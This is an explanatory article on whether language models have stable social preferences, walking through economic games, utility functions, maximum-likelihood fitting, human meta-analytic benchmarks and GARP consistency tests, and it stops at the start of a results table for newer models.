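# Do language models have stable social preferences? Fitting utility functions to their choices in economic games

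## The games, the utility functions and how they are fitted

A person has social preferences if they will give something up because they care about other people's payoffs or how those people behaved. Examples are giving part of a windfall to a stranger and paying to punish a cheat. Economists study these preferences with small games played for money. Fehr and Charness (2025) review the evidence in *Social Preferences* and conclude that purely self-interested subjects are a minority.

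Since about 2023, researchers have had large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, play the same games. A researcher asks a model many questions like "how would you divide $100 with another player?" and finds the utility function (a formula that scores each outcome) that best explains its choices. Economists call this structural estimation. The fitted formula gives the weight that the model seems to put on its own payoff, on the other player's payoff and on the gap between them. If these weights are stable across situations, they could help predict how a model would bargain or share on somebody's behalf. Researchers disagree about whether they are stable, and the dispute is largely about details of games and formulas that economists designed for people.

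### The games

In the dictator game, one player divides a sum of money and a second player, usually anonymous, receives whatever the first gives. The recipient has no move, so giving cannot be a way to win cooperation or avoid revenge. A dictator who gives does so out of altruism or a dislike of being ahead. A one-shot choice like this, with no response to anticipate, is an elicitation task.

The ultimatum game adds a veto. A proposer offers a share of a sum, and the responder accepts or rejects it. If the responder accepts, both get the proposed amounts; otherwise, both get nothing. A responder who cares only about money accepts any positive offer, but *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation* (Fehr and Schmidt, 1999) summarized the experiments to that date and found that people frequently reject low ones. Most offers were between 40 and 50 percent of the sum, and almost none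 were below 20 percent. A responder may reject an offer because they dislike getting less than the proposer or because they want to punish a stingy proposer, and the rejection alone doesn't show which. Offers are even harder to interpret, because a selfish proposer who fears rejection will also offer a large share.

In the trust game, the first player can send money to the second, the experimenter multiplies it (typically by three), and the second player can send some back. The amount sent depends on both the first player's generosity and their trust that the second player will return some. The amount returned may reflect reciprocity, which means giving up money to reward kind treatment or punish unkind treatment, or it may reflect only concern for the two players' payoffs. Charness and Rabin pointed out in *Understanding Social Preferences with Simple Tests* (2002) that returns are typically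 in line with what people share in dictator games, where nobody has done them a kindness first.

In a public goods game, each of several players decides how much to put into a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot and divides it equally among them, choosing the multiplier so that each dollar contributed returns less than a dollar to the contributor but more than a dollar to the group as a whole. Contributions can reveal concern for the group's total payoff, but they also depend on what players expect the others to contribute.

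Many experimenters then add a punishment stage, in which players see one another's contributions and can pay to reduce another player's earnings. In a last or only round, the punisher gains nothing by doing so, so punishment reveals negative reciprocity or envy of a free rider who has come out ahead. Groups that would otherwise mostly free ride can sustain cooperation once punishment is possible, and Fehr and Schmidt set out to explain this contrast.

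### Three utility functions

Their explanation is that some people dislike inequality, and dislike it more when they are on the losing side. For two players the utility of player i is

U_i = x_i − α · max(x_j − x_i, 0) − β · max(x_i − x_j, 0)

where x_i is the player's own payoff and x_j the other's. The envy parameter α is the utility lost per unit by which the other player is ahead. The guilt parameter β is the utility lost per unit by which the chooser is ahead. At most one of the two penalties applies to any outcome.

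If a dictator with $10 keeps 8 and gives 2, the gap is 6. With β = 0.25, that outcome is worth 8 − 0.25 × 6 = 6.5 to the dictator, more than the 5 from an equal split. With β = 0.6, it is worth only 4.4, so the equal split is better. Each dollar given away costs the dictator one dollar and narrows the gap by two, so the formula predicts a gift of nothing when β is below 0.5 and exactly half when it is above. Real dictators often give something in between, which is a known weakness of the linear form. Envy, measured by α, affects the responder in the ultimatum game. A responder offered 2 out of 10 gets 2 − 6α from accepting and zero from rejecting, and so rejects if α is above one third.

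Fehr and Schmidt restrict the parameters to β ≤ α and 0 ≤ β < 1. The first restriction means that players dislike being behind at least as much as being ahead. A negative β would describe somebody who enjoys being ahead. Fehr and Schmidt believe such people exist, but leave them out because they hardly affect the outcomes of the games in the paper. A player with β = 1 would be willing to throw away a dollar just to reduce their lead over another player, which they find implausible. They set no upper limit on α, the weight on being behind. A player with α = 4 who is behind will give up $1 to take $1.25 from the player who is ahead, and they think some real subjects would do this.

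Inequality is not the only thing a generous person might care about. Some people will give up equality if the total gets bigger, and an ordinary dictator game cannot show this, because every division adds up to the same sum. Andreoni and Miller (2002), in *Giving According to GARP*, varied the price of giving instead. Their 176 subjects divided tokens that were worth between one and four points each, often with one value for the person who kept them and another for the person who received them. (Budgets that cross in this way also permit the test in the title, which checks whether any one sensible utility function could lie behind a person's choices.) The formula has constant elasticity of substitution, CES for short:

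U = [a · own^r + (1 − a) · other^r]^(1/r)

Here a is the weight on the chooser's own payoff, and 1 − a is the altruism weight. The exponent r, which most papers write as ρ, determines how willing the chooser is to give up equality for a larger total payoff. At r = 1, the chooser considers only the weighted total of the payoffs. As r falls toward minus infinity, the chooser cares increasingly about whoever has less and moves toward equal payoffs.

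One of the actual budgets gave the subject 60 tokens, worth one point each if kept and two if passed. Suppose a is 0.5, so that both players count the same. A chooser with r = 0.5 does best by passing 40 tokens, which leaves 20 points for the chooser and 80 for the other player. A chooser with r = −1 does best by passing about 25, for roughly 35 and 50 points. If kept tokens are instead worth two points and passed tokens one, the r = 0.5 chooser ends with 80 points and leaves 20, while the r = −1 chooser ends with about 50 and leaves 35. If kept and passed tokens were worth the same, both choosers would split them evenly. Estimating r therefore requires seeing how giving changes as the relative value of kept and passed tokens changes, which a study that runs only plain dictator games cannot do.

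People differ widely in how they divide the tokens. In Andreoni and Miller's sample, 23 percent were perfectly selfish, 14 percent always equalized the payoffs, and 6 percent always gave the tokens to whoever got more points for them. The other 57 percent were close to one of these types but didn't match it exactly.

Both formulas so far look only at payoffs. They give the same answer whether the other player has just been generous or just been greedy. Charness and Rabin let history in:

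U = (1 − w) · own + w · other

The weight w on the other player's payoff equals ρ when the chooser is ahead and σ when the chooser is behind, and it drops by θ if the other player has misbehaved. With θ set to zero, this is the Fehr-Schmidt function with ρ = β and σ = −α. Unlike Fehr and Schmidt, Charness and Rabin allow σ to be either negative, which means envy, or positive, which means a willingness to help somebody who is already better off.

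Suppose the chooser can take 400 for each player, or accept 375 so that the other gets 750. The second option is worth 375 + 375w, so a chooser with σ = 0.1 values it at 412.5 and picks it. If the other player has just behaved badly and θ is 0.15, w falls to −0.05 and the option's value to about 356, so the chooser takes the 400. When Charness and Rabin gave subjects this choice, about half gave up the 25 if the other player had made no move. If the other player had first turned down a safe 550 for each, which looks greedy, the share fell to 7 percent in Barcelona and 18 percent in Berkeley. The available payoffs were the same in both cases, so a utility function that depends only on payoffs can't explain the drop.

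### From choices to parameters

None of these formulas allows for mistakes or changes of mind. Read literally, a single choice that breaks the pattern would refute it. Researchers therefore add a random-utility, or softmax, choice rule, under which better options are chosen more often but not always:

P(option k) = exp(U_k / λ) / sum over all options m of exp(U_m / λ)

The noise parameter λ sets how often the chooser departs from the best option. When λ is near zero, the chooser almost always picks the best option, and as λ grows, the choice approaches a random pick. Some papers, including Charness and Rabin's, use the inverse, 1/λ, and call it precision. λ is different from generation temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a language model samples its output, although raising the temperature can increase the fitted λ.

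Maximum likelihood then picks the parameter values that make the observed choices most probable. For example, a player chooses three times between an equal split and an unequal one that gives them $8 and the other player $2. The equal split gives each player $7 the first time, $5 the second and $4 the third. The player takes the equal split the first two times and the $8 the third. With λ fixed at 1 for simplicity, we can check whether β = 0.25 or β = 0.6 makes these choices more probable.

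| Observed choice | Probability if β = 0.25 | Probability if β = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 each, over 8 and 2 | 0.62 | 0.93 |
| 5 each, over 8 and 2 | 0.18 | 0.65 |
| 8 and 2, over 4 each | 0.92 | 0.60 |
| All three (the likelihood) | 0.105 | 0.360 |

With β = 0.25, the unequal outcome is worth 6.5, so an equal split of 5 each is worth 1.5 less and has a probability of 1/(1 + e^1.5), or 0.18. The other entries are calculated the same way, and multiplying down a column gives the likelihood. The data are more than three times as probable under β = 0.6 as under β = 0.25. Tossing a coin would give them a probability of 0.125, which is slightly higher than under β = 0.25. A computer tries all values instead of two, and here it would find the highest likelihood near 0.61. It adds logarithms because the product of several hundred probabilities is a very small number.

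The example also shows that a perfectly consistent chooser gives the researcher a range for β but no best value within it, which matters a good deal for language models. Every β between 1/2 and 2/3 explains all three choices perfectly, so if λ is estimated too, the fit keeps improving as λ shrinks. Both guilt and envy can be estimated well only if some choices could leave the chooser ahead and others could leave the chooser behind. A dictator who never offers more than half is never behind, so those offers carry little information about envy.

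Likelihoods also let researchers ask whether an extra parameter earns its place. Charness and Rabin fitted their function to 903 choices. Pure self-interest reached a log-likelihood of −593.4 (closer to zero is better). Adding a weight on the other player when the chooser is ahead raised it to −527.9. Adding a separate weight for being behind brought it only to −527.7, which is no real gain. In the full model ρ came out at 0.424 and σ at 0.023, and misbehavior lowered the weight by 0.111. (Their table prints that last figure with a minus sign, against the convention of their own formula, but the text leaves no doubt that the weight falls.)

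In the choice between 400 each and 375 for oneself with 750 for the other player, these estimates and their fitted precision of 0.015 imply that 44 percent of subjects help when the other player has made no move, close to the half who did. After a greedy move they imply that about 30 percent help, but the real figures were 7 and 18 percent. One set of parameters fitted to many games therefore predicts the direction of the effect but misses much of its size. In Fehr-Schmidt terms, the same estimates correspond to a guilt parameter of 0.42 and an envy parameter of about zero, the reverse of the ranking that Fehr and Schmidt assume. Charness and Rabin warn that the fitted values depend on which games they chose to run.

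### A language model as the subject

To test a language model on an economic game, researchers write the game out as text. Ross, Kim and Lo (2024) did this in *LLM economicus?*, an early study of models from the GPT-4 generation. They put the rules and the answer format in the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation) and the particular turn, such as an offer to accept or reject, in the user's message. They sent each prompt 100 separate times. They counted a model's answers only if it first passed a competence test, which required it to calculate correctly what each player would earn from a given offer. Three of the nine models failed this test for the ultimatum game.

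In *What Do LLMs Want?*, Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) use the likelihood method on newer open-weight models. In one of their dictator prompts, they tell the model that the pot is $510 and ask what proportion it will offer, requesting a short rationale and a number between 0 and 1. They treat the possible offers, in steps of a tenth of the pot, as the options in a softmax rule and estimate envy, guilt and noise together. They could not report parameters for one model, Google's Gemma 3, because it offered zero every time. In contrast, Ross and colleagues estimated an enormous envy parameter for Llama 2 13B because it rejected every ultimatum offer.

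All the human studies that Nunnari and Pozzi collected in their meta-analysis (below) offered money, but nobody pays the model. The $510 exists only in the prompt, and the model loses nothing outside the text when it makes a "costly" choice. A fitted β therefore summarizes what the model writes in response to prompts about money. Cook and colleagues say explicitly that models do not actually want anything.

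A hundred answers to one prompt are draws from a single distribution and should not be counted as a hundred subjects. More draws make the estimate for that prompt more precise, but they don't show how the model would respond to a different prompt. A prompt can also give the model a personality, which can change its choices. *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (Horton, Filippas and Manning, 2026) tested models on the Charness-Rabin dictator choices. A model told that it cared only about equity chose the equal outcomes, while one told to care about efficiency chose the largest total. With no such instruction, some models chose efficiently and others tended to be selfish. This steering is useful in that paper because its purpose is to simulate people, but a study of the model's own preferences has to look at its choices without the instruction.

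The last difference is that the subject's training data includes the literature on these games. Horton and colleagues worry that a model may recite published results. They checked for this in a separate experiment on the fairness of price rises by translating the question into ten languages and changing the goods and the setting. Cook and colleagues found a similar problem in the dictator game, where Microsoft's Phi 4 justified an offer of 40 percent by saying that offers of 40 to 50 percent are commonly accepted. That is a sound reason in the ultimatum game, but in their dictator game a rejection leaves the whole pot with the dictator, so acceptance should not matter.

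### Human reference values

Papers on language models usually compare their estimates with a human average, most often from a meta-analysis by Nunnari and Pozzi (2022), which exists in two versions with different numbers. The July version, *Meta-Analysis of Inequality Aversion Estimates*, pooled 81 estimates of envy and 85 of guilt from 26 articles. The December version, *Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates*, pooled 145 estimates of envy and 144 of guilt from 40 articles.

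| Human estimates | Envy (α) | Guilt (β) |
|---|---|---|
| July 2022 version, average | 0.426 (0.240 to 0.620) | 0.290 (0.212 to 0.366) |
| December 2022 version, average | 0.467 (0.302 to 0.642) | 0.331 (0.266 to 0.396) |
| December version, individual choices only | 0.24 | 0.37 |
| December version, strategic games only | 0.83 | 0.23 |

The ranges in brackets are 95 percent intervals for the average. The later version is the better reference because it uses about 70 to 80 percent more estimates of each parameter. In both versions, average envy is well below the 0.85 average of the distribution Fehr and Schmidt assumed in 1999, while average guilt is close to their 0.315.

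The bottom two rows matter more than the choice of version. Individual choices are tasks like the dictator game, in which nobody else's move affects the outcome. In strategic games such as the ultimatum game, measured envy is more than three times as large and guilt is smaller. Nunnari and Pozzi interpret the gap in envy as a sign that α reflects reciprocity as well as a dislike of inequality when there is an opponent to resent. Their data also fit poorly with the restriction β ≤ α, since envy was no larger than guilt in 83 of the 140 cases with both parameters. A model that has played only dictator games should be compared with α = 0.24 and β = 0.37, and one that has played only ultimatum games with α = 0.83 and β = 0.23. Comparing either with the overall average would mix differences between models and people with differences between games.

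Some restatements of these figures are unreliable. Cook and colleagues give the human values from Nunnari and Pozzi as ln(α) = −0.86 and ln(β) = −0.71, which is 0.42 and 0.49. But they swap the letters, so their α is guilt (the penalty for being ahead) and their β is envy. Their value for guilt, 0.42, is close to the July average for envy, and their value for envy, 0.49, is not the average of either parameter in either version. In logarithms, the December averages are −0.76 for envy and −1.11 for guilt.

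## Three answers to whether a model has stable social preferences

A fitted guilt parameter or altruism weight summarizes the choices a researcher collected. Calling it a fact about the model is a stronger claim, because the number must also hold for other choices. A stable profile is a set of social-preference parameters that belongs to one model version and holds across games, repeated samples, temperatures and equivalent wordings.

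Researchers give roughly three answers to whether models have stable social preferences. On the utility view, a model's choices are consistent enough for a utility function to summarize them, so researchers can estimate, audit and steer that function. On the disposition view, training gives each model version a character that shows across games, but a utility function alone can't fully describe it. On the prompt view, the fitted numbers describe how a model responds to a particular prompt, and the model itself has no preference profile. The labels are for convenience, and several of the researchers below would accept parts of more than one view.

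### Preference as description and as cause

Some of the disagreement comes from two meanings of "preference". The word can mean a compact summary of choices, or something inside the chooser that causes those choices and would go on causing similar ones in new situations.

The economists' formal test shows only whether a utility function can describe a set of choices. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) restates the central result, Afriat's theorem: a set of budget choices could come from maximizing a sensible utility function exactly when the choices satisfy GARP, the consistency test in the title of Andreoni and Miller's paper. GARP depends only on prices and choices, so a one-line program that always equalizes the two players' payoffs satisfies it. That program has a utility function in Afriat's sense, although nobody would say that it cares about fairness. Passing the test also doesn't guarantee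 that the next choice will be consistent with the earlier ones.

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, point out that a model answering with a single token (a word or part of one) already follows a random-utility rule. The network computes a score, called a logit, for every token it could produce, then applies the softmax rule to these scores, with the generation temperature τ setting the noise. Researchers have to infer a person's utility from choices, but anyone with access to a model's weights can read its logits directly. If each logit equals κ times the option's utility, plus a constant that all options share, the λ that a researcher would fit to the choices is τ/κ.

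This reveals the scores but doesn't show that they are preferences, because the rule holds for any model and any prompt, however erratic the resulting choices. Buchanan and Foster therefore test consistency separately, asking whether a model's default is stable enough to count as a preference. They study investment risk, not generosity, and find that the ranking of options is more stable than the strength of preference between them. The rule also describes one token at a time. Cook and colleagues ask for a short rationale as well as an amount, and if a model writes the rationale first, the scores for the amount depend on that rationale.

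### The utility view

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, argued for this view in two steps. They first checked whether the budget choices of GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model, were consistent enough for some well-behaved utility function to explain them. The choices in their main condition passed, so they then fitted particular functions, including the CES function for giving. They concluded that a model can act as if it were a rational decision maker, but they did not study what produces the choices.

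Chen and colleagues also declined to estimate preferences in two conditions. One stated prices as points per unit instead of units per point, and the other replaced the continuous budget with a list of eleven options. Consistency fell sharply in both, and they did not think a well-behaved utility function described the choices. Declining to estimate preferences from inconsistent choices makes the utility view more credible, since best-fitting parameters can be computed for almost any data.

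Cook and colleagues also attribute the regularities to training. Models learn from human writing, and developers then adjust them using people's judgments of their answers. Developers intend some of the resulting tendencies, such as politeness and caution, while others are unplanned. Cook and colleagues use "want" as shorthand for how a model responds to incentives, norms and context. Small differences between repeated answers are consistent with this view because the softmax rule allows for noise.

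The practical aim is for a company that lets a model negotiate or divide resources to estimate the model's utility parameters, decide whether they are acceptable and try to change them. Cook and colleagues test three ways to change them: disguising the social context of a task, giving the model a persona, and adding a control vector, which shifts the network's internal activity in a chosen direction.

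On this view, a model's preferences can be stable even if they are sensitive to context, provided that sensitivity is predictable. Cook and colleagues find that models become more self-interested when a division of money is presented as something else, such as a currency exchange, and report that context shifts preferences in consistent directions. They reply to sceptics that newer models can behave coherently under tightly controlled prompts, even though those prompts still affect behaviour.

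But if β takes one value when the prompt describes sharing and another when it describes currency exchange, the researcher still has two utility functions and needs a rule for choosing between them. Cook and colleagues include context in the definition of a preference, which makes their position easier to defend but brings it close to the prompt view.

Orderly choices can also have causes unrelated to payoffs. Chen and colleagues suggest that a model facing an unfamiliar price format may fall back on phrases that are frequent in text about allocation, such as "50-50 split". In a plain dictator game, a model that repeats this phrase produces the same data as one that puts negative weight on being ahead, so a researcher would fit β above 0.5 to both.

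### The disposition view

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) describes models as having "strategic personalities", patterns of choice that training creates and that capability tests don't measure. In Affonso's account, models play auctions and other competitive games alike because they absorb similar mathematics and logic from shared training text. They differ in how much they cooperate because developers then fine-tune them differently. Each personality is specific to one version of a model, since a developer's next model may cooperate far less, or far more, than its last.

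On this account, a single altruism weight leaves out too much. How often a model cooperates is a poor predictor of how much it demands in bargaining, so Affonso treats the two as separate dimensions. Models can also cooperate at the same rate while following different policies. In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two players earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. Suppose two models cooperate for most of a ten-round game whose end they know. If one cooperates to keep its partner cooperating, it has no reason to continue in the last round, whereas the other still has a reason if it treats cooperation as worthwhile in itself. Affonso also distinguishes models by what they do after a defection, such as whether they ever cooperate again.

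This approach describes the models' behavior without fitting a utility function, and the interpretation can be wrong. A model that cooperates in the last round may not have worked out that the other player can no longer respond. Affonso acknowledges this, and also that comparing finished models cannot show which part of training made them different.

In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) keep the utility function but add a model of how choices follow from it. They argue that a researcher who assumes perfect maximization will mistake errors in reasoning for preferences.

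A simplified version of one of their games shows how. A model and its partner play a public goods game for two rounds. Each token a player contributes returns 0.6 tokens to both players. The model knows that in round two its partner will copy whatever it did in round one. The model loses 0.4 tokens on each token it contributes in round one, but gets back 0.6 when the partner copies it, for a net gain of 0.2. A purely selfish model that looks ahead therefore contributes. A model that considers only the current round contributes only if its altruism weight is above 0.4. Either model could contribute in round one, but we can tell them apart in round two because the selfish model stops contributing.

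Now suppose the model keeps its tokens in round one. Short-sightedness easily explains this choice, but no altruism weight between 0 and 1 can explain it for a player who looks ahead, because contributing would have raised both players' totals by 0.2. A dislike of inequality cannot explain it either, because contributing would not have changed the gap between the totals.

Abels and colleagues allow for such explanations with a choice rule that mixes two kinds of planning:

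P(action) = (1 − ε) · [(1 − ω) · P_ahead + ω · P_now] + ε / (number of actions)

P_ahead is calculated from all remaining rounds, possibly with less weight on later ones, and P_now from the current round only. The weight ω is the probability of short-sighted planning, and ε is the probability of a lapse, or random choice. Both P_ahead and P_now include softmax noise and a tendency to repeat or avoid the previous action. The researchers estimate all these parameters together with the weights on the model's own payoff, the partner's payoff, inequality and an environmental outcome.

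A good fit to past choices proves little when there are so many parameters. Abels and colleagues therefore start from assumptions that favor straightforward maximization, and judge the fit by how well it predicts choices in scenarios and games they left out of the fitting. They treat a preference as a hidden quantity whose stability needs testing, which is more cautious than inferring a cause from one orderly set of choices. They also tell the language model the partner's rule in advance, so that wrong guesses about the partner are less likely to be mistaken for preferences. They concede that their method does not uniquely separate preferences from decision-making.

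The evidence for dispositions is weakest on whether they persist when a game is worded differently. Abels and colleagues used a single description of each game, and Affonso planned tests with other cover stories but did not run them at scale. A pattern that recurs across many games may still depend on a prompt style those games share.

### The prompt view

*Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) makes the broadest case for this view, although it studies models' cultural values, not economic games. The paper lists three assumptions that evaluators often make without checking. Stability means the measured values persist when the format changes but the meaning doesn't. Extrapolability means results on a few issues predict results on others. Steerability means a prompt can reliably make a model take a specified perspective. All three were unreliable in the models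 tested, and the paper calls the outputs "largely constructed responses to specific elicitation paradigms".

For example, GPT-4o ranked the value of lives in different countries when it had to favor one, but chose "no preference" whenever that was an option. An ordinary dictator game doesn't have that option. The model has to name an amount, and an equal split is the closest it can come to favoring nobody. So a large fitted β might reflect a neutral answer rather than a dislike of being ahead.

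People's survey answers depend on format too, but Khan and colleagues found that trivial format changes often affected models' answers by more than the typical difference between countries in human answers. Studies of social preferences need a similar comparison. If reversing the order of the options changes α by more than the gap between two models, there is little point in calling one model more envious than the other.

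Ross and colleagues developed their doubts while fitting utility functions themselves. Most of the models they tested, now several generations old, did not behave consistently across settings. They warn that a utility function does not completely describe behavior, that a model may be repeating answers to games in its training data, and that such experiments assume a model would do what it says it would do.

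Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, accepts revealed-preference tests as diagnostics of a trained system, but not as evidence of a stable utility function in the welfare-economics sense, where utility represents how well off someone is. One reason is that results vary with the prompt, model, version and type of decision. Another is that the classical theory assumes a single agent choosing from explicit budgets, whereas a language-model test uses the prompt in place of the budget and the generated text in place of the purchase. When discussing how developers learn rewards from human feedback, Rawat adds that many different reward functions can explain the same behavior.

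This caution damages the utility view less than it may appear to, since neither Chen and colleagues nor Cook and colleagues claim that a model is better off when its preferences are satisfied. Khan and colleagues also say that stability may hold in specific circumstances and that their work does not make such evaluations fundamentally invalid. The defensible form of the prompt view is therefore a presumption that a fitted number describes a model together with a prompt until somebody shows that the number holds when the prompt changes.

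### Five questions that separate the views

Proponents of all three answers agree that prompts affect choices and that results for one version of a model may not hold for the next. None of them claims that a model feels a wish to be fair. They disagree about whether anything in a model's fitted parameters carries over when the task changes. Five questions bear on this disagreement, and for each question, some possible results would count against each view.

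| Question | Against the utility view | Against the disposition view | Against the prompt view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are choices within one task consistent? | Frequent violations of GARP under ordinary wordings | Violations that noise, habit and short-sighted planning cannot explain | Consistent choices under many formats, all fitting the same function |
| What do the parameters measure? | Estimates that depend on stock phrases or the list of permitted offers more than on payoffs | Payoff weights that predict just as well without planning, habit or a wider profile | Giving that responds to its price in the same way under different wordings |
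| Does a model reciprocate, or does it expect something back? | Apparent generosity that disappears when the other player cannot respond | A version that reciprocates in one game and ignores similar treatment in another | The same response to kind and unkind treatment under different cover stories |
| Do games agree? | Parameters from one game that fail to predict another | Profiles that predict a new game no better than the average of all models | Accurate prediction of a new game, with new text and no refitting |
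| Do estimates survive resampling and rewording? | Unpredictable shifts in parameters between equivalent wordings | Equivalent wordings that change which versions look more cooperative | Similar parameters across many equivalent wordings |

Internal consistency comes first because a function that cannot describe one set of choices cannot describe several. Failing this test is stronger evidence against the utility view than passing is for it, as the payoff-equalizing program shows. On the prompt view, a model's choices could be perfectly consistent within each format but fit different parameters in different formats.

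Even if a model's choices are consistent, α and β may not measure how it weighs payoffs. They may instead reflect a memorized result or a neutral reply. Changing the price of giving helps to tell these apart, because the price should affect the choices of a model that weighs payoffs but not those of a model that repeats a stock answer.

Reciprocity raises a different problem, because a model's expectations can change while its preferences stay the same. A model may send more money in a reworded trust game because the new text makes the other player sound reliable. Holders of the utility or disposition view could attribute this to a change in belief and still maintain that the model's preferences are stable. They would need evidence, such as results from a version of the game in which the prompt specifies what the other player will do.

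Of these tests, agreement across games would be the strongest evidence against the prompt view, since each game needs a different prompt. But requiring identical parameters is too strict. Nunnari and Pozzi found that estimates of envy in humans are also much larger in strategic games than in individual choices. A fairer standard is whether a model's choices in one game help predict its choices in another.

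The last question covers several kinds of change. Stable answers to one repeated prompt are not evidence against the prompt view, but changing the temperature is a sharper test. If a utility function correctly describes the scores behind one-token answers, raising the temperature should raise λ in proportion and leave α and β unchanged.

The difficulty in testing whether preferences are stable under rewording is deciding which prompts are equivalent. Reversing the order of two options does not change the game. Presenting a gift as a currency exchange keeps the amounts the same but may remove any reason to think about sharing, so even a person with stable preferences might choose differently.

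## Whether a model's giving fits any utility function

GARP tests whether any sensible utility function could explain a set of choices. Researchers can apply it without first fitting a function or assuming its shape. However, they need to vary the price of giving across budgets, which plain dictator games don't do.

### Budget lines and GARP

Suppose a dictator has 100 tokens to spend on payoffs. Each dollar for the dictator costs one token, and each dollar for the other player costs two. On a graph, the pairs of payoffs that use up all the tokens form a straight line called the budget line. On a second budget, the prices are reversed. The dictator takes $20 and gives $40 on the first budget, then takes $40 and gives $20 on the second.

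| | Cost of 20 for self, 40 for other | Cost of 40 for self, 20 for other |
|---|---|---|
| First budget (prices 1 and 2) | 100 tokens, chosen | 80 tokens |
| Second budget (prices 2 and 1) | 80 tokens | 100 tokens, chosen |

On the first budget, the dictator could have had the 40-20 outcome for 80 tokens and used the remaining 20 to raise the other player's payoff from $20 to $30. Turning that down implies a strict preference for 20-40 over 40-20. The choice on the second budget implies the opposite preference by the same reasoning. The dictator gives more when giving is more expensive, and the two choices violate GARP because no utility function that rises with the payoffs can fit both.

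A chooser reveals a preference for A over B by taking A when B cost no more. A chooser who reveals a preference for A over B and for B over C also reveals one for A over C. Choices satisfy GARP if, whenever they reveal a preference for A over B, the chooser never took B when A was strictly cheaper.

Varying only the size of the pot can never reveal a violation, because the budget lines are then parallel and whatever the dictator picks on the larger budget is unavailable on the smaller one. A violation is possible only if the lines cross or at least touch.

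Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, sets out how Afriat's theorem connects GARP to utility. The choices satisfy GARP exactly when somebody can find a utility level u for each chosen outcome and a positive number m for each budget such that, for every pair of choices s and t,

u_s − u_t ≤ m_t · (cost of outcome s at the prices of budget t − cost of outcome t at those prices)

The number m_t is roughly what one more token is worth on budget t. If such numbers exist, the choices maximize some continuous, increasing and concave utility function. Concavity implies that each further dollar to a player adds no more utility than the last. In the example, the inequalities are u_2 − u_1 ≤ −20·m_1 and u_1 − u_2 ≤ −20·m_2. Adding them gives 0 ≤ −20·(m_1 + m_2), which is impossible when m_1 and m_2 are both positive.

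The theorem guarantees that some utility function fits, and usually many do, but these need not include the CES function or any other standard formula. *Inferring Hidden Motives* (2025) compared 526 utility models on human choices and found none of the standard forms in the top tier.

### Measuring how far choices miss

One inconsistent choice is enough to violate GARP, so researchers usually also report a score, most often the critical cost efficiency index (CCEI). To compute it, they shrink each budget to a fraction e of its size when deciding which rejected outcomes the chooser could have afforded. The CCEI is the largest e at which the contradictions disappear. In the example, each rejected outcome cost 80 of the 100 tokens, so the contradiction disappears when e falls to 0.8, which is the CCEI. *Does Anxiety Improve Economic Decision-Making?* (2026) compares a 5 percent loss on this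 index to throwing away 5 percent of one's budget.

Andrews notes that the CCEI can equal 1 even when GARP fails, if a rejected outcome cost exactly the whole budget. Drawing prices at random makes such ties very unlikely. A bigger problem is that scores depend on the test's design. Aguiar and Kashaev (2026), in *GARP-EFM*, analyzed an investment experiment in which 154 people each faced 50 budgets with three goods. Only 13 percent passed GARP, and the mean CCEI was 0.870. These people had many more chances to contradict themselves than subjects who score 0.97 on 25 budgets with two goods, so their lower scores don't necessarily mean they were less sensible.

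A test can also be too easy to pass. In the two-budget example, a third of each line lies inside the other budget, and a violation requires choosing from that third on both lines. Somebody picking points at random would do so only one time in nine. Researchers measure how demanding a test is by simulating choosers who pick a random point on every budget line. The share who violate GARP is the test's power against random choice, and it rises quickly as more lines cross.

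### GPT-3.5 Turbo in 2023

Chen and colleagues ran this test on GPT-3.5 Turbo in 2023. The model is now several generations old, but the study is worth examining because it includes fitted altruism parameters as well as consistency scores.

The instructions told the model to act as a human decision maker. In each of 25 rounds, it divided 100 tokens between itself and a randomly matched stranger. A token's value was drawn separately for each player and ranged from 10 cents to a dollar. The researchers ran the 25 rounds 100 times at a generation temperature of 0. They also gave the tasks to 347 people, divided among three versions of the wording, and paid about one in 30 of them a bonus based on a real decision.

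The test was hard to pass by luck. Of the simulated random choosers, 99.9 percent violated GARP, and their CCEI averaged about 0.72.

| Social tasks, standard wording | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Human subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Mean CCEI | 0.997 | 0.967 |
| No violation of GARP | 81% of runs | about 52% of people |
| Altruism weight, 1 − a (all choices pooled) | 0.488 | 0.265 |
| CES exponent r (all choices pooled) | 0.520 | 0.330 |
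| Standard deviation of the altruism weight across runs or people | 0.019 | 0.203 |

Chen and colleagues estimated the parameters only for runs and people with a CCEI of at least 0.95. In these estimates, the model put almost as much weight on the stranger's payoff as on its own, while people put nearly three times as much weight on their own payoff as on the stranger's.

The low spread across runs is less impressive than it looks, because the 100 runs behave much like one subject who took the test 100 times. At temperature 0 a model's answers hardly vary, so the runs differ mainly in their prices. Another of the researchers' checks supports this. They built 10,000 artificial subjects, each with 25 choices drawn at random from those of real subjects. Of the artificial subjects built from human choices, 99.8 percent violated GARP, because different people want different things. Only 26 percent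 of those built from GPT's choices did, not far above the 19 percent of real runs with a violation.

GPT's choices mostly remained consistent even when the researchers shuffled together answers from separate conversations. This also supports the utility view. A model that can see its earlier answers might stay consistent by copying them, but copying cannot fully explain consistency across separate conversations.

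However, the model became less consistent under both of the format changes described earlier. With 11 listed outcomes to choose from, its mean CCEI in the social tasks fell to 0.871. With prices reworded as tokens per dollar, it fell to 0.698, slightly below the average for random choosers. The budgets had not changed. People also became less consistent with the reworded prices, but only a little. Across all four kinds of task in the study (the others concerned risk, waiting and food), their CCEI fell by about 0.03 on average and GPT's by about 0.15.

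### Newer models

In *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025) repeated the social budget tasks on four newer models, with 100 runs each. They assigned no persona and left the temperature at each model's default. In the main version, they presented one budget at a time, kept the earlier rounds visible, and let the model answer freely. In other versions, they put all 25 budgets into one prompt or listed 21 possible divisions for the model to choose from.

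| Mean CCEI, social tasks | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3 | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
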